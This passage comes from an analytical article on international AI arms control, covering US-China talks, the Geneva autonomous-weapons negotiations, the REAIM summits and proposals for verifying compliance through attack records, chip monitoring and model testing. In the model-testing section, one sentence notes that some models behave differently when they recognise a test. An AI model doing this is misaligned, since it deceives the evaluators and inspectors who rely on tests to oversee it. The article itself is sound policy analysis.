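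It is unclear whether the two governments agree on a name for the technology. In September the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, but if a Chinese negotiator took it to mean AI that far outperforms people, the understanding would not apply to any weapon now in service.

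The United States and China have been more specific about talking to each other. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected them also to compare how they test advanced models before release.

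A warning channel does not need inspectors, because a government whose drone has strayed over a border has its own reasons to explain what happened. But the channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump has shown little interest in going further than this. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. Bessent sees no conflict between competing for the lead and keeping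 humans involved in military decisions. He may be right, since the understanding as he describes it does not require either side to build less.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years.

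States at the UN arms conference did not agree on whether a planned text on autonomous weapons will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on their side in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as supporting or being open to negotiations, so the number firmly in favour may be lower.

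The convention works by consensus, which gives every member a veto. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Russia's argument has some merit, since an army must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon it uses. But those laws assume that a person makes the judgement, and it is unclear whom a court should punish when a machine judges wrongly.

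The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because states have agreed to write something down after twelve years of discussion, but those that objected to a treaty can still block one in 2028.

China's position shows that a ban's effect depends on how it defines the weapons. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that could not be switched off, were indiscriminate in their effects and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so banning it would be easy to accept and would change almost nothing.

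States that want a treaty could write one without the states that object, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States never joined that treaty, yet its forces used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the three decades after 1991. A treaty among willing states can therefore create a stigma that influences states outside it. But the American military could do without mines then, and it is now asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars for drones.

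### The summits on responsible use

A separate series of meetings, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), aims only for voluntary principles. Both the United States and China endorsed the first statement, at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States did.

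The commitments in the 2026 text were modest. Governments would keep humans responsible for AI weapons, maintain clear chains of command, test systems thoroughly and share information about their oversight where national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were reluctant because they faced a "prisoner's dilemma" and did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries did not. That explanation fits the testing commitment poorly, because an army that tests its weapons properly gets weapons that work. The reluctance makes more sense if a government thinks testing will slow it down, and Hegseth's January memorandum treats testing that way.

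### Having a weapon and using it

Some arms agreements forbid states to own a weapon, while others only restrict what they do with it.

| Agreement | Having the weapon | Using it | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Banned | Banned by implication | None |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Allowed, but not passing it on | Banned | None |
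| Landmines, 1997 | Banned, apart from a few for training | Banned | No standing inspectors |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | A human must decide on nuclear use | None |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent describes it | Allowed | A human must be involved in major operations | None |

Inspectors can verify a ban on possession by looking for the weapon, which is how they confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed the last declared stocks of chemical weapons. Inspectors can still miss weapons, as they did in Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit on use lets states keep the weapon, so inspectors may have no violation to find until a war starts.

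Software makes compliance even harder to check. A drone that finds a target by itself but waits for its operator's approval to attack may differ by a few lines of code from one that doesn't wait. An inspector could confirm that the drone waits, and the army could load a different version the next day. Watching the drone in battle would not help much either, because an attack looks the same with or without human approval.

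Requiring an officer to press a button to approve each strike may not ensure much human judgment. An officer who approves 100 strikes an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each. He is involved in every one, but he may only be accepting the recommendations on his screen.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose checking records of attacks instead of the weapons. Armies would record each attack, including the video the operator saw and the command he gave. They would keep the recording secret but give an international body its *hash*, a short code computed from the file that would change if the file were altered. If someone alleged an unlawful attack, the body could ask for that recording and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

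This would make it hard to alter recordings later, but an army could still fake a recording before computing the hash, or leave some attacks out. The method also suits expensive drones better than cheap ones. An army that uses millions of cheap drones would have a great many recordings to keep, and the enemy often destroys or jams the equipment needed to send them back.

### What inspectors could look at

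Inspectors can check limits on very large AI models more easily, because the data centres that train them are hard to hide. But satellite images and electricity bills cannot show whether the chips inside are training a chatbot or a program that breaks into power grids.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers are following limits on training large AI models. Each advanced chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, compare their snapshots with the record and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, so that inspectors knew how many existed.

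Checking chips at random is good at catching large projects. If one chip in a hundred is doing forbidden work, inspectors who check 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 is, they need to check about 30,000 for the same chance. A frontier model would be hard to hide, but an army could easily hide a program that recognises tanks, because it can train one on a handful of chips.

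Other proposals reveal less about what the chips are doing. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the computer gets a reply within that time, the chip must be less than 100 km away. This would expose servers smuggled from Singapore to China, unless the smuggler had tampered with the chips. Researchers at RAND have suggested chips that can exchange data quickly only with a fixed set of neighbours, which would stop an owner from joining many small clusters into one large enough to train a frontier model.

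Company records and staff are the least technical source of evidence. Inspectors could compare a company's purchases of chips and electricity with what it had declared, and interview its engineers. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than years of spying had. But an engineer in Beijing who reported a secret military project to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

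Inspectors could also test the models themselves, for example by checking whether a model can write working attacks on computer systems. But the model's owner could show them a weaker version, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Results also go out of date when the developer trains the model further.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues review these methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They think states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers, so that a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Even a perfect system would cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and would do nothing about an open-weight model that an army had already downloaded.

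A political objection may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often reveals too much to the other side. The United States would learn how far behind China was, or China would learn how US targeting software worked and how to fool it. A government considering sabotage could use a register of data centres as a list of targets. Years of international inspections at Iran's main enrichment plants did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing them.
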